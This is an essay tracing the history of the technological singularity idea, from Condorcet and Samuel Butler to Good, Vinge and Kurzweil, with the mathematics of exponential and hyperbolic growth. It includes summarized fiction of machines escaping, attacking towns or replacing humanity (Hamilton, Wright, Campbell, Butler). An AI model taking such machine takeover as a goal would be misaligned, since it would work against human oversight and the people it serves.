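# Origins and Intellectual History of the Technological Singularity

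## What does "technological singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually the creation of minds more intelligent than humans, ends human affairs as people know them or makes the future impossible to foresee. The name comes from mathematics and physics. A function has a singularity where its value becomes infinite, and physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density.

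The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word "singularity" to history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with his late friend John von Neumann about accelerating technological progress. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a clever enough machine would design a cleverer one and set off an "intelligence explosion". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its usual name in essays of 1983 and 1993, comparing it to a black hole, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

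These men did not all mean the same thing, and other writers have added their own meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Anders Sandberg, 2009) lists nine. Who had the idea first therefore depends on which meaning is used.

### Three claims

Most uses of the term involve one or more of three claims. The acceleration claim is that technical or historical change keeps getting faster and is heading towards a limit. The explosion claim is that an artificial mind can surpass its makers and design a better successor, starting an accelerating cycle of improvement. The horizon claim is that people living before a singularity cannot predict or understand what follows it.

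The best-known version of this division comes from a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. Yudkowsky described three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. Sandberg credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing the same groups in 1998.

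His Accelerating Change school holds that technological change speeds up because it feeds on itself, while people intuitively expect only as much change as they have already lived through. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of artificial intelligence fairly precisely. The Event Horizon school holds that minds above the human level will make the future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, just as you could not predict where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played as well as Deep Blue. The Intelligence Explosion school holds that because intelligence produces technology, a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size,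 as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three together. He wrote that the core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend today's curve of computing power to 2099 and expect smarter-than-human machines to arrive along the way. Extending the curve past their arrival assumes that the machines won't change the pace of progress, which the strong explosion claim denies, and that people can foresee what the machines will do, which the strong horizon claim denies. The obvious way to avoid these conflicts is to trust the curve only until the machines arrive.

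Vinge's own version of the horizon was fairly mild. In *Singularity*, a reply to a group of critics, Vinge (1998) reduced his case to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and the second was that the advances after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. The economist Robin Hanson, one of the critics, found little to object to in that wording but disagreed about the timing. He said most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of technology might produce superhuman minds and a world hard to picture, but Vinge expected the minds within decades and the unrecognisable world a few years later.

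The black hole analogy also causes confusion, because an event horizon both blocks the view from outside and prevents anything that crosses it from returning. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon", and *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reads the phrase as meaning a point of no return. This differs from the horizon claim, because a change can be irreversible even if people can foresee where it leads.

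### Each claim without the others

None of the three claims implies another, and one case for each is enough to show it.

Acceleration can do without the rest. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recount. The curve contains no made minds, only people having children, and a very crowded world is not one that earlier people would have been unable to understand. (Population growth fell away from the curve after about 1970, and a month before the date, as Li and colleagues note, the number of people was still finite.)

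An explosion could occur on its own. Suppose invention continues at a steady pace for two centuries, and then one laboratory builds a machine that can redesign itself. The explosion claim would be true even though there was no long acceleration to extrapolate. If the machine and all its successors also kept an aim that the builders chose and understood, outsiders could predict roughly what the machines would bring about, though not how. There need not be a horizon either, then, at least not of the strong kind.

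A horizon could occur without acceleration or an explosion. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year and eventually passes it. If people design all the machines, there is no acceleration and no machine designs another, yet people may be unable to follow what the machines above their level are doing. Sandberg adds that the crossing could still come as a surprise, since people notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it.

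In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) concluded that all careful descriptions of a singularity by the middle of this century combine acceleration, a discontinuity in history, and superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the human. This fairly describes the version most people encounter, but the three ideas can be separated in practice as well as in thought experiments. Eden also discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, the next step need be no more important than the earlier ones.

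Several of Sandberg's nine meanings fall outside the three claims or overlap with them only slightly. Some writers mean only the appearance of superintelligence, however it comes about. Others mean a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a global superorganism, or a crisis that arrives when a society becomes too complex to stay stable. A few have used the word for the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and starts to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers expect. Yudkowsky dismissed that definition because it specifies a moment but not its consequences. Sandberg's ninth meaning is progress that becomes infinite in a finite time, which he says few people, if any, think plausible.

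### The steps of the explosion claim

The explosion claim is really a chain of three steps, and an author can hold the earlier ones without the later:

1. A made mind can surpass its maker.
2. It can design its own successor.
3. The cycle speeds up.

Good's second step followed from his first by definition, since he counted designing machines among the activities at which his machine would excel. Without that definition, the second step does not necessarily follow. Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objected that being good at a task is not the same as being able to make yourself better at it. He pointed out that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that people had improved the learning algorithms behind them, which had not improved themselves. That example is now dated. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists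 AI systems that have found better optimisation methods for training neural networks, helped to write the code of new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. Walsh's distinction still stands, and it is important for older authors, who often imagined a superior machine without asking whether it would build anything.

The step from better successors to an accelerating cycle can also fail. Walsh imagines a series of machines in which each improves on the one before, but each improvement is half the size of the last. If the first machine has an intelligence of 100 and the first redesign adds 50, the next adds 25 and the one after that adds 12.5. The improvements continue forever, but no machine reaches 200.

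### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Writing on the technological singularity often uses "exponential" loosely to mean "very fast". This obscures the difference between exponential growth, which remains finite at any given time, and growth that becomes infinite within a finite time. Only the second kind produces a singularity in the mathematical sense.

If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its size, it grows exponentially. It doubles about every 0.69 units of time and reaches about 22,026 at time 10. It keeps rising forever, but it is finite at every time. If x instead grows at a rate equal to its size squared, it follows the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 − t) and becomes infinite at time 1.

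| Time | Growth at rate x | Growth at rate x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 22,026 | no value |

The hyperbola reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. x takes half a unit of time to go from 1 to 2, a quarter to go from 2 to 4, and an eighth to go from 4 to 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. Any power above 1 also produces an infinity in finite time. If x is raised to the power 1.1 instead of squared, the infinity moves from time 1 to time 10. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, wrote that the most solid finding of all the models is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth.

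Von Foerster's population curve was a hyperbola. Li and colleagues apply the same family of equations to AI systems that do AI research, using an exponent of 1.39 and a starting pace equivalent to one doubling every four and a half months. With these values, the basic equation reaches infinity after 16.65 months. They offer the numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. Because the same formula has been used for both population and software, the shape of a curve does not show which claim it supports.

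The most famous argument of this sort concerns computer speed. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, published a model of it in 1985, and Ord gives a simple version. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The programs now run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. After twenty doublings, the computers are about a million times faster than at the start, and roughly two minutes of the four years remain.

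In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion. The machines in the story do the same thinking as before, but faster.

Nobody expects those last two minutes to go as described, and Ord's analysis shows why. Real improvements come in cycles, such as designing a new chip or training a new model, and each cycle takes time. For ability to become infinite by some date, the times of all the cycles must add up to a finite total and the gains must add up to an infinite one. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, because their sum eventually passes any number. For the same reason, cycles lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on are not short enough. And if no cycle can be shorter than some minimum, say a day, ability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the gains. With one doubling per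 cycle, growth would settle at a doubling a day, which is extremely fast but still exponential.

Ord also finds a band of growth between the two familiar kinds, which is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and grows at a rate equal to its size times its logarithm passes a million by time 3 and is a 45-digit number by time 5. Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

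Definitions differ on whether a technological singularity requires a mathematical one. Hutter defines a singularity strictly, as infinite change in a finite time, and then says that the laws of physics will probably prevent it. Walsh takes the technological singularity to be exponential growth in machine intelligence, which has no mathematical singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on the hyperbolic models believes in the infinity; they treat it as a sign that the model must break down before the date when it reaches infinity. This reading seems sensible, and it means that refuting the infinity does little to refute the broader idea, since almost everyone who uses the word would still accept it for growth that departed from the hyperbolic curve after a millionfold increase.

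Whether growth counts as exponential also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line when measured by Elo rating, the standard score for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so claims about the shape of its growth are less certain than they seem.

### What "first" can mean

Accounts of the singularity credit different people because they answer three different questions. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that Good first formulated the idea. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) reports that singularitarians, the people who expect a singularity, credit von Neumann. Yudkowsky credits Vinge.

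Ulam's sentence using the word "singularity" was published in 1958, 25 years before Vinge's essay, but Vinge turned the passing expression into a name.

Another question is who first stated the argument, with or without the word "singularity". The acceleration claim and the explosion claim have different origins. *Making AI Inevitable* traces the acceleration claim to the historian Henry Adams and his 1904 "Law of Acceleration", which did not depend on machines that design machines. To count as a source of the explosion claim, a text must contain all three steps. A Victorian who wrote that machines would one day surpass people had the first step, but he shares the credit with Good only if there is evidence that he had the other two.

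The remaining question is who first stated the horizon, the claim that people today cannot know what comes next. This is different from saying that human affairs will end or change beyond recognition, which an author may well have written without ever thinking of the horizon.

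## Who first argued that made minds could outgrow their makers?

In 1847 an American religious magazine published the idea that calculating machines might one day correct their own faults and think beyond human ability. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, argued at length, and partly in jest, that machines would replace people as the dominant beings on earth. The idea of machines designing better machines came later, in magazine stories from 1929 and 1932. None of these texts quite contains the full claim of an intelligence explosion. All of them predate the electronic computer, though whether this shows that the idea did not depend on one is a separate dispute.

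### Condorcet and Godwin

Some accounts start earlier. Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019), in *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, wrote that Condorcet "was the first to account for a singularity in the human intellectual faculties". They give the date 1795 but no page number, and their bibliography does not list Condorcet's book.

The Marquis de Condorcet was a French mathematician and revolutionary whose sketch of the history of the human mind was published in 1795, after his death. In its last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he described a feedback loop in which progress in the sciences improves teaching, better teaching speeds up the sciences, and the effect of each on the other keeps growing. As evidence, he offered the young man just out of school who might know more of the principles of mathematics than Newton did. Better notation, tables and instruments would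 let a mind of the same strength take in more and more. Condorcet insisted that this kind of progress did not require the mind itself to improve.

Condorcet then asked whether it might improve anyway. Breeders had changed domestic animals, and he thought that education might alter the bodily organisation on which intellect depends, and that parents might pass on the change. Better minds would then raise still better minds. This is the closest he came to the explosion claim, but the resemblance is weak because the improved minds are children, whom nobody designs, and the chapter includes no artificial minds.

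Condorcet's loop also doesn't head towards a singularity in the mathematical sense. He called human improvement "indefinite" and, using the length of human life as his example, gave the word two possible meanings. A quantity might rise for ever towards a ceiling that it never passes, like Walsh's series of machines that never reaches 200. Or it might eventually exceed any given number, given "the immensity of ages". He said that nobody yet knew which meaning applied to the human species. Neither meaning requires anything to become infinite by a particular date. In another part of the book, which the University of Pittsburgh reprints as *Progress of the Human Mind*, Condorcet wrote that progress would "vary in speed" but never go backwards, which doesn't sound like a curve that keeps steepening. The word "perfectibility" can mislead too. Keith Michael Baker, who translated the chapter in 2004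 for *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, noted that it suggests absolute perfection more strongly in modern English than in eighteenth-century French, and mostly chose words such as "betterment".

One sentence in Condorcet resembles the horizon claim. He considered whether a growing population might one day outgrow its food supply, and replied that by then people would have knowledge of which "our short-sighted understandings can scarcely form an idea". But he opened the same chapter by arguing that a philosopher can forecast the future of mankind from its past, much as a scientist forecasts from the laws of nature. The statement by Lara and colleagues is therefore wrong on any of the usual meanings of "singularity". Condorcet does deserve credit for an early and clear account of knowledge that speeds up its own growth.

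Two years earlier, the English political philosopher William Godwin had published a bolder forecast in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793). He argued that the mind already has some power over the body, that mind is by nature progressive, and that its power would therefore extend "beyond any bounds we are able to prescribe to it". He conjectured that people would learn to do without sleep and might cease to die. This conjecture was part of his reply to critics of social equality, who said that a happy society would breed until it starved. Godwin answered that people who no longer cared much for the pleasures of the senses would stop having children. He thought this would be an advantage, because truth would no longer have to begin again with each generation.

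In Godwin's future, then, the same people go on improving and have no successors, natural or artificial. The claim of an intelligence explosion, by contrast, depends on a mind producing a different and better one.

Thomas Malthus replied to both men in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), objecting that a conjecture unsupported by any indication in the past is not philosophy. Godwin had tried to meet this sort of objection in advance. He wrote that predicting eclipses would have seemed as wonderful as perpetual youth to Europeans in the time of Achilles. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls a thing impossible because it is strange, but it doesn't help us decide which strange things will happen.

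### Machines that mend themselves

An anonymous magazine column soon joked about perfectibility and machinery together. *My Common-Place Book. No. VII*, recorded in the index *Science in the Nineteenth-Century Periodical*, marvelled that the soul was "getting irresistible, and all by the force of steam!" One of its targets was a fashionable method of teaching languages.

Other writers of the time were thinking about machines that make machines. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, whose history of self-reproducing machines covers most of the texts discussed below, added an early case in an *Afterword* (2024). In 1833 the German inventor John Adolphus Etzler promised a paradise without work, in which machines fitted with moulds would produce everything people needed, including more machines and more moulds. His financial estimates assumed that the number of machines would grow tenfold each year, so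 that one machine would become a million in six years. Etzler didn't suppose that the later machines would be cleverer than the first. Copying can multiply machines without improving their design, and many of the Victorian texts that people now read as early singularity literature concern copying.

The 1847 passage is an exception. In it, a magazine called the *Primitive Expounder* discussed a report by the editor of another paper, the *Common School Advocate*. On the way to Cincinnati, the editor had come across a man introducing a calculating machine. It added, subtracted, multiplied and divided at the turn of a crank, and its promoter said it would remove the need to think. The editor feared it would ruin schoolchildren, who could get their answers without effort. The *Expounder* went further, asking whether such machines, once people had improved them, might work out how to cure their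 own faults and then produce "ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind".

The magazine was very probably the *Expounder of Primitive Christianity*, whose title, dates and place of publication all fit. Access Genealogy lists it as an organ of the Universalist Church, which taught that God would finally save everyone, and places it in Jackson and Ann Arbor, Michigan, between 1843 and 1848. A library record gives its subtitle as "devoted to theoretical and practical religion". The remark would therefore have had a religious readership, but that doesn't make it a religious prophecy. The complaint is about schooling, and its only religious language is the phrase "mortal mind".

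The passage states the explosion claim surprisingly well. The machine surpasses human minds by working out its own improvements, which is close to designing a successor. But the passage leaves out the acceleration. Once the machine has remedied all its defects, it has nothing left to improve, and the writer imagined no second round in which the improved machine finds improvements the old one could not have seen. The writer also gave no reason to expect any of this, since the passage is only a sarcastic exclamation at the end of a news item.

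### Butler's argument

Butler did give reasons, and he drew them from Darwin. He had sailed for New Zealand in 1859, not long after leaving Cambridge, and read *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. The letter applied Darwin's theory to machinery and reached an unwelcome conclusion.

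Butler began by observing that machines had made "gigantic strides" between the lever and the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants had advanced slowly. Machines evolve quickly because people do the selecting, as a footnote about his tobacco pipe helps to explain. Early pipes had a broad, flat foot under the bowl so that a smoker could rest the pipe on a table without scorching it. By Butler's time only a useless little bump remained, like the rudimentary organs that Darwin's readers knew from animals. Butler wrote that such leftovers are rarer in machines because people discard what they don't need more promptly than nature does.

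Butler then asked what sort of creature would succeed mankind as ruler of the earth, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that people were steadily giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and that this power would one day serve machines as intellect serves people. Machines would become stronger than their makers and better at self-control, without envy, greed or a guilty conscience. Humans would then be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans. Butler thought people might live quite comfortably this way, because machines would have good reason to treat them well and would not want to eat them, as people eat sheep.

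Butler thought the machines would also need us. People would feed them, repair them when they broke down, and bring their young into the world. He first said that this last task would "remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he allowed that machines might grow reproductive organs of their own, since their owners would like nothing better. Until then, they would depend on people to reproduce, though he noted that machinery already helped to make machinery.

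Near the end of the letter, Butler argued that machines would eventually rule because every day more people spent their lives tending them. He called for the immediate destruction of every machine. If readers replied that this was impossible, he wrote, their reply proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". But being unable to give up machines shows only that people depend on them, and people also depend on wheat without being governed by it. Butler had himself written that the dependence was mutual, and that machines would suffer at least as badly from the loss of mankind as the British would if they lost all their animals and their foreign trade together.

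In the letter, Butler argues that machines will surpass people, but he doesn't describe machines designing their successors. As in racehorse breeding, the rapid improvement comes from human selection, and the people doing the selecting don't get any cleverer as the machines improve. In an intelligence explosion, the designer has to improve along with the design.

Butler came closer in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which develops the case in three chapters called "The Book of the Machines." *Babbage Meets Darwin* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces what he added to his 1863 letter. Machines in the letter had no reproductive organs of their own, and in the novel Butler argues that they don't need any. Bees help flowers reproduce, and only some of the ants in a colony breed, yet nobody denies that flowers and ants are alive. Butler compared a complicated machine to "a city or society" and asked how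 many machines had been made without the help of other machines. Machines could therefore reproduce as a whole population, with human beings as one part of it.

In the novel, people go along with this because whoever makes or buys a better machine gains by it, so they spend enormous effort "in making machines breed better and better". Butler saw no limit to the improvements that might accumulate from one generation of machines to the next, though people would still be the ones making them. Because machines would make strong and weak people equally powerful, bodily strength would stop mattering to survival, and the human body might become rudimentary, like the foot of a tobacco pipe.

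Taylor and Dorin trace the idea of the technological singularity back at least as far as Butler's work of the 1860s, where they find "glimmerings" of it. That is fair if a singularity means a profound change in human life brought on by superior machines, which is roughly their definition, but Butler supplied only the beginning of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Alan Turing still referred to Butler in 1951 when he discussed the prospect of superior machines.

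### How far was Butler joking?

Much of the letter is plainly comic. Besides the tobacco pipe, Butler describes the human race longing to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", though he says their courtship and marriage seem a long way off. He borrows from Hamlet's speech on suicide to describe the machines' untroubled minds, listing "the insolence of office" among the things a steam engine will never suffer. He ends by presenting the subject "gratis" to the members of the Philosophical Society. The comedy makes it hard to believe that he wanted his readers to destroy their machines.

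Critics have never agreed on the purpose of Butler's joke. Taylor and Dorin report that some think he was supporting Darwin and others think he was criticising him. The novelist E. M. Forster, who admired Butler and learned from him, called him "a master of the oblique" who mixed the actual with the impossible until readers could not tell them apart.

Butler kept returning to the subject, which is the best evidence that he meant something by it. He published two more essays on it in 1865, one of which, "Lucubratio Ebria", nearly reverses the 1863 letter. In it, machines are extra limbs of the human body and have made people what they are: "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". By 1872 he was worried again and described machines as parasites. Changing sides twice in nine years suggests that he had no settled prophecy to deliver, but he would probably have dropped the matter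 sooner if he had only been having fun. He seems to have been trying out an analogy that he found both absurd and difficult to refute.

Butler stated the argument in *Erewhon*, but it is risky to quote the novel as his considered opinion. Taylor and Dorin note that its characters speak the lines, and assume that the lines represent Butler's own thinking because the chapters grew out of his earlier essays. But Butler took conflicting positions in those essays, so they do not settle whether he believed the argument's conclusion.

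### A machine that learns, and one that does not feel

In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later one of the most influential economists of his age, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a discussion club in Cambridge. Butler had referred only vaguely to "self-acting power", but Marshall described a mechanism. When two of the machine's many wheels turn together, the machine links them with a light band. The band tightens each time they turn together again, so that one wheel then tends to turn the other. This is a mechanical version of learning by association. A second level of circuitry, which he called the Cerebrum, would let the machine think ahead about sequences of events.

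Marshall supposed that such a machine might make others like itself, with small accidental differences, and that the ones best suited to their surroundings would last longest. A very powerful one might "discover laws that we have not yet attained to" and search for its own coal. It would then surpass people, at least in science. But its descendants would improve through natural selection, not because it designed them to be better, so the improvement would have no reason to speed up as the machines grew wiser. Few people could have learned of the paper's ideas. The club was small, though its members included the logician John Venn, and the text did not appear in print until 1994.

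George Eliot reached a much larger public with "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Its narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They first put unskilled labourers out of work and then the most intellectual people, until the human race fades out. The machines only reproduce, and Eliot's own addition was that they feel nothing. They carry out changes as intricate as those of human language, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Butler suspected that she had taken the idea for the chapter from *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think that she could have reached it independently, since she knew Darwin and had read the *Origin* within days of its publication.

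Wilford Hall, an American writer, considered the idea that a machine might produce something better than itself in 1891 and thought it ridiculous. He was arguing that life must have had a divine creator. He seems to have accepted that a machine might copy itself, but said that no inventor expects a machine to "evolve other inventions even still more complex than itself". Producing something more complex is what distinguishes an intelligence explosion from copying.

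### The machines become designers

Several writers of the early twentieth century imagined artificial beings that built one another without improving from one generation to the next. In *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), by the Hungarian humorist Frigyes Karinthy, musical machines on another planet assemble new members of their kind in a factory, with six or seven working on each. Karinthy calls the new machines "equals". In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers rise against mankind, and the plot depends on a written formula they need to make more of themselves.

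Karinthy's novel also shows why it is hard to say who was first. Taylor and Dorin (2018) said in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* that they had searched mainly in English and might have missed works in other languages. They had missed Karinthy's novel, which was written in Hungarian and came to their attention only after their book was out. A German or Russian magazine may well have published an even earlier story of machines that design machines.

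In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), a sacked professor builds an artificial brain out of metal and gives it arms. The brain escapes and builds giants to attack the surrounding towns. It could perhaps have built its equal but chose not to. The giants have some intelligence, but the brain avoids the professor's mistake of making a machine powerful enough to revolt. Hamilton thus gave a reason why a chain of ever better machines might stop early, since a machine clever enough to build its superior might also be clever enough to see the danger in doing so.

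The British writer S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", published in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929, is the earliest story Taylor and Dorin know of in which machines designing their own offspring is a central theme. According to their *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, Wright projected the quickening pace of invention in his own day into the far future. His machines first learn to do without human servicing, then to reproduce, then to plan the next generation, and the human race dies out. Like Butler, he suggested that only destroying the world's machinery could have prevented this outcome.

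"Automata" also comes closer to the horizon claim than anything in Butler. Wright said that people of the early twentieth century could no more have imagined what was coming than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could have foreseen "the dim magnificence of a cathedral dome". The ape lacks the mind to picture the cathedral, and Wright put his own contemporaries in the same position. His version of the explosion claim is less complete. His machines surpass people and design their successors, but the acceleration in the story begins as a trend in human invention and, at least in Taylor and Dorin's account, doesn't result from having better designers.

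The scientists of the 1920s were mostly interested in remaking people. J. B. S. Haldane's lecture *Daedalus* (1923) is best remembered for its forecast of children grown outside the womb, which would change how people are born but would not have an artificial mind design their successors. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal went further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined space colonies in hollow globes about ten miles across, which would build new globes, compete for sunlight and eventually spread to other stars. Bernal thought that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end", so he imagined the inhabitants replacing more and more of their bodies with artificial parts.

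Yet Bernal expected people to stay in charge. He had considered the possibility of artificial life that improves by itself, but he expected people to make artificial life serve human purposes and not to let it evolve freely "except for experimental purposes". His superior minds are human minds that have rebuilt themselves, and although a globe might contain the makings of a "new and better globe", the colonists build it.

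Lists of precursors usually include Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) for its great artificial brains, which design the species that comes after them. By that description, the novel has made minds that surpass their makers. But its story spans immense stretches of time, and one such succession does not amount to an accelerating cycle.

John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) comes closest to the full claim. In the story, people and intelligent machines live together on good terms, with humans supplying the creativity the machines lack, until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines then design a far more intelligent machine, which starts a series of further designs, each more sophisticated than the one before. The last of these defeats the invaders, though by then it has the earth to itself. One of the last two humans takes comfort that evolution will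 continue in a "better flesh", which doesn't need thousands of years to advance a step but "overnight leaps ahead to new heights".

In Campbell's story, a made mind surpasses its makers and designs a successor, which designs another, and so on, faster than biology can match. It is less clear whether the cycle speeds up. Campbell compares machines with flesh, and a process can be enormously faster than natural evolution even if each round takes as long as the one before. For an explosion, the rounds must get shorter or the gains bigger because the designers are getting better, and that connection appears in neither Taylor and Dorin's plot summary nor the speech about flesh.

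A story also doesn't have to explain why machines would surpass their makers. In "The Last Evolution," an invasion sets off the decisive round of design. In "The Machine" (1935), Campbell instead has the people of another planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make better versions of itself. It succeeds, and looks after them so well that they lose their intelligence and begin to worship it. It finally leaves so that they will have to learn to live without it.

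## Who first calculated that history was speeding towards a limit?

The American historian Henry Adams made the first such calculation in a 1909 essay. He divided the history of human thought into phases, made each phase last the square root of the one before, and concluded that thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster followed with a population curve that reached infinity in November 2026. Both calculations concern only the acceleration claim.

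People had been predicting dates for the end of the world since at least the Jewish revolt against Rome in 66–70 AD. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) lists about 280 such predictions, most of which involve God destroying the world. Adams instead calculated his date from the pace of history. Someone may have done this before him, but no earlier calculation of this kind is well known.

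### Adams and the law of squares

Adams had wanted for years to measure history as physicists measure energy. In 1900 he spent hours in front of the dynamos at the Paris Exposition, and he wrote to a friend that the new period "will break its damned neck" if it tried to keep up its speed. He wanted to know where the acceleration would end. Hatch, in *History, Science, and Metaphor*, shows that others also applied physics to society. In the same year, the inventor Nikola Tesla told magazine readers that they could treat mankind as a moving mass, with energy equal to half the mass times the square of its velocity, and he wanted to know how to increase that energy.

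He dated his answer, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it after his death, in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams took the word "phase" from Willard Gibbs, a Yale physicist who had worked out when ice, water and vapour can exist together. He proposed to treat thought as a substance that also passes abruptly from one phase to another. He replaced pressure with the attraction that nature's forces exert on the mind, and temperature with acceleration. He also drew on the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who taught that human thought passes through theological, metaphysical and scientific stages. Adams kept the idea of stages but rejected Comte's divisions.

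Adams considered one change of phase indisputable. Between 1500 and 1700, Galileo, Bacon and Descartes had turned thought from religion to mechanics, and the Church had confirmed the change by condemning Galileo. Adams therefore dated a Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900. He thought the dynamo and the discovery of radium had ended it.

He estimated the rate of change from the nineteenth century, when coal output gave a measure of the power that steam had added. He calculated that the force available to society had doubled ten times between 1800 and 1900, or increased roughly a thousandfold. The curve reminded him of "the old, familiar law of squares", and he assumed that the average motion of each phase was the square of the motion in the phase before. To find how long the phases lasted, he reversed the rule and took square roots.

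| Phase | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | about 4 | 1921 |

Adams then considered a reader who thought the Mechanical Phase would last another century. In that case the phase would last 400 years in all, the next two would last 20 years and about four and a half years, and the end would come in about 2025. That date, which looks uncanny today, depends on the round hundred years Adams chose to add.

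He was vague about what the limit would be like. In the last phase, thought would have no subject but itself and might settle into a long stationary period. If people instead gained control of cosmic forces, the results might be as surprising as water turning to vapour. He compared his own generation to an ape a hundred thousand years earlier. If asked how to perfect itself, the ape would have wanted to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, and would have felt "no conscious wish to become a mathematician". The comparison is a fair statement of the horizon claim, and it came twenty years before the similar image of the ape and the cathedral in Fowler Wright's story.

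### Why the square roots do not work

Adams knew the argument was shaky. He offered it "merely for the amusement of guessing" and admitted on the first page that Gibbs's phases were not the phases of history. His brother Brooks recalled that Adams "dearly loved paradox" but insisted that he never trifled with subjects like this one.

Gibbs's rule applies to systems at equilibrium. If a system has C components and P phases present together, then C − P + 2 of its conditions can vary independently. For liquid water alone, temperature and pressure can both vary independently. When ice and water coexist, only one of them can, and ice, water and vapour can coexist only at a single temperature and pressure. As Hatch explains, Adams took from the rule the idea that a substance jumps between phases with nothing in between. That idea might support a belief in sudden change, but the rule can't be used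 to calculate when a change will happen or how long a phase will last, because it doesn't include time.

The law of squares has the same problem. In physics, the inverse-square law describes how a force such as gravity weakens with distance, which is no reason to expect the speed of one era to be the square of the previous era's speed. Adams named the Ethereal Phase after the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Einstein had shown in 1905 that physics could do without it. Hatch calls Adams's view of science "irrevocably Newtonian".

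The worst fault is in the arithmetic. The square root of a length of time is not a length of time, so the answer depends on which unit of time the historian uses.

| Unit | Mechanical Phase | Next two phases | End of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centuries | 3 | 1.73 and 1.32 | 2205 |
| Years | 300 | 17.3 and 4.2 | 1921 |
| Months | 3,600 | 60 and 7.7 | 1905 |

Even when time is measured in years, the rule implies no limit. Taking square roots of 300 repeatedly gives 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it. Each further phase would therefore last more than a year, and there could be any number of them. Adams reached an end in 1921 only because he could think of no phase after the ethereal one.

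### An equation for doomsday

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) made a much better calculation in *Doomsday*, with data, a mechanism and a margin of error. They gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and discarded any that seemed only to repeat another.

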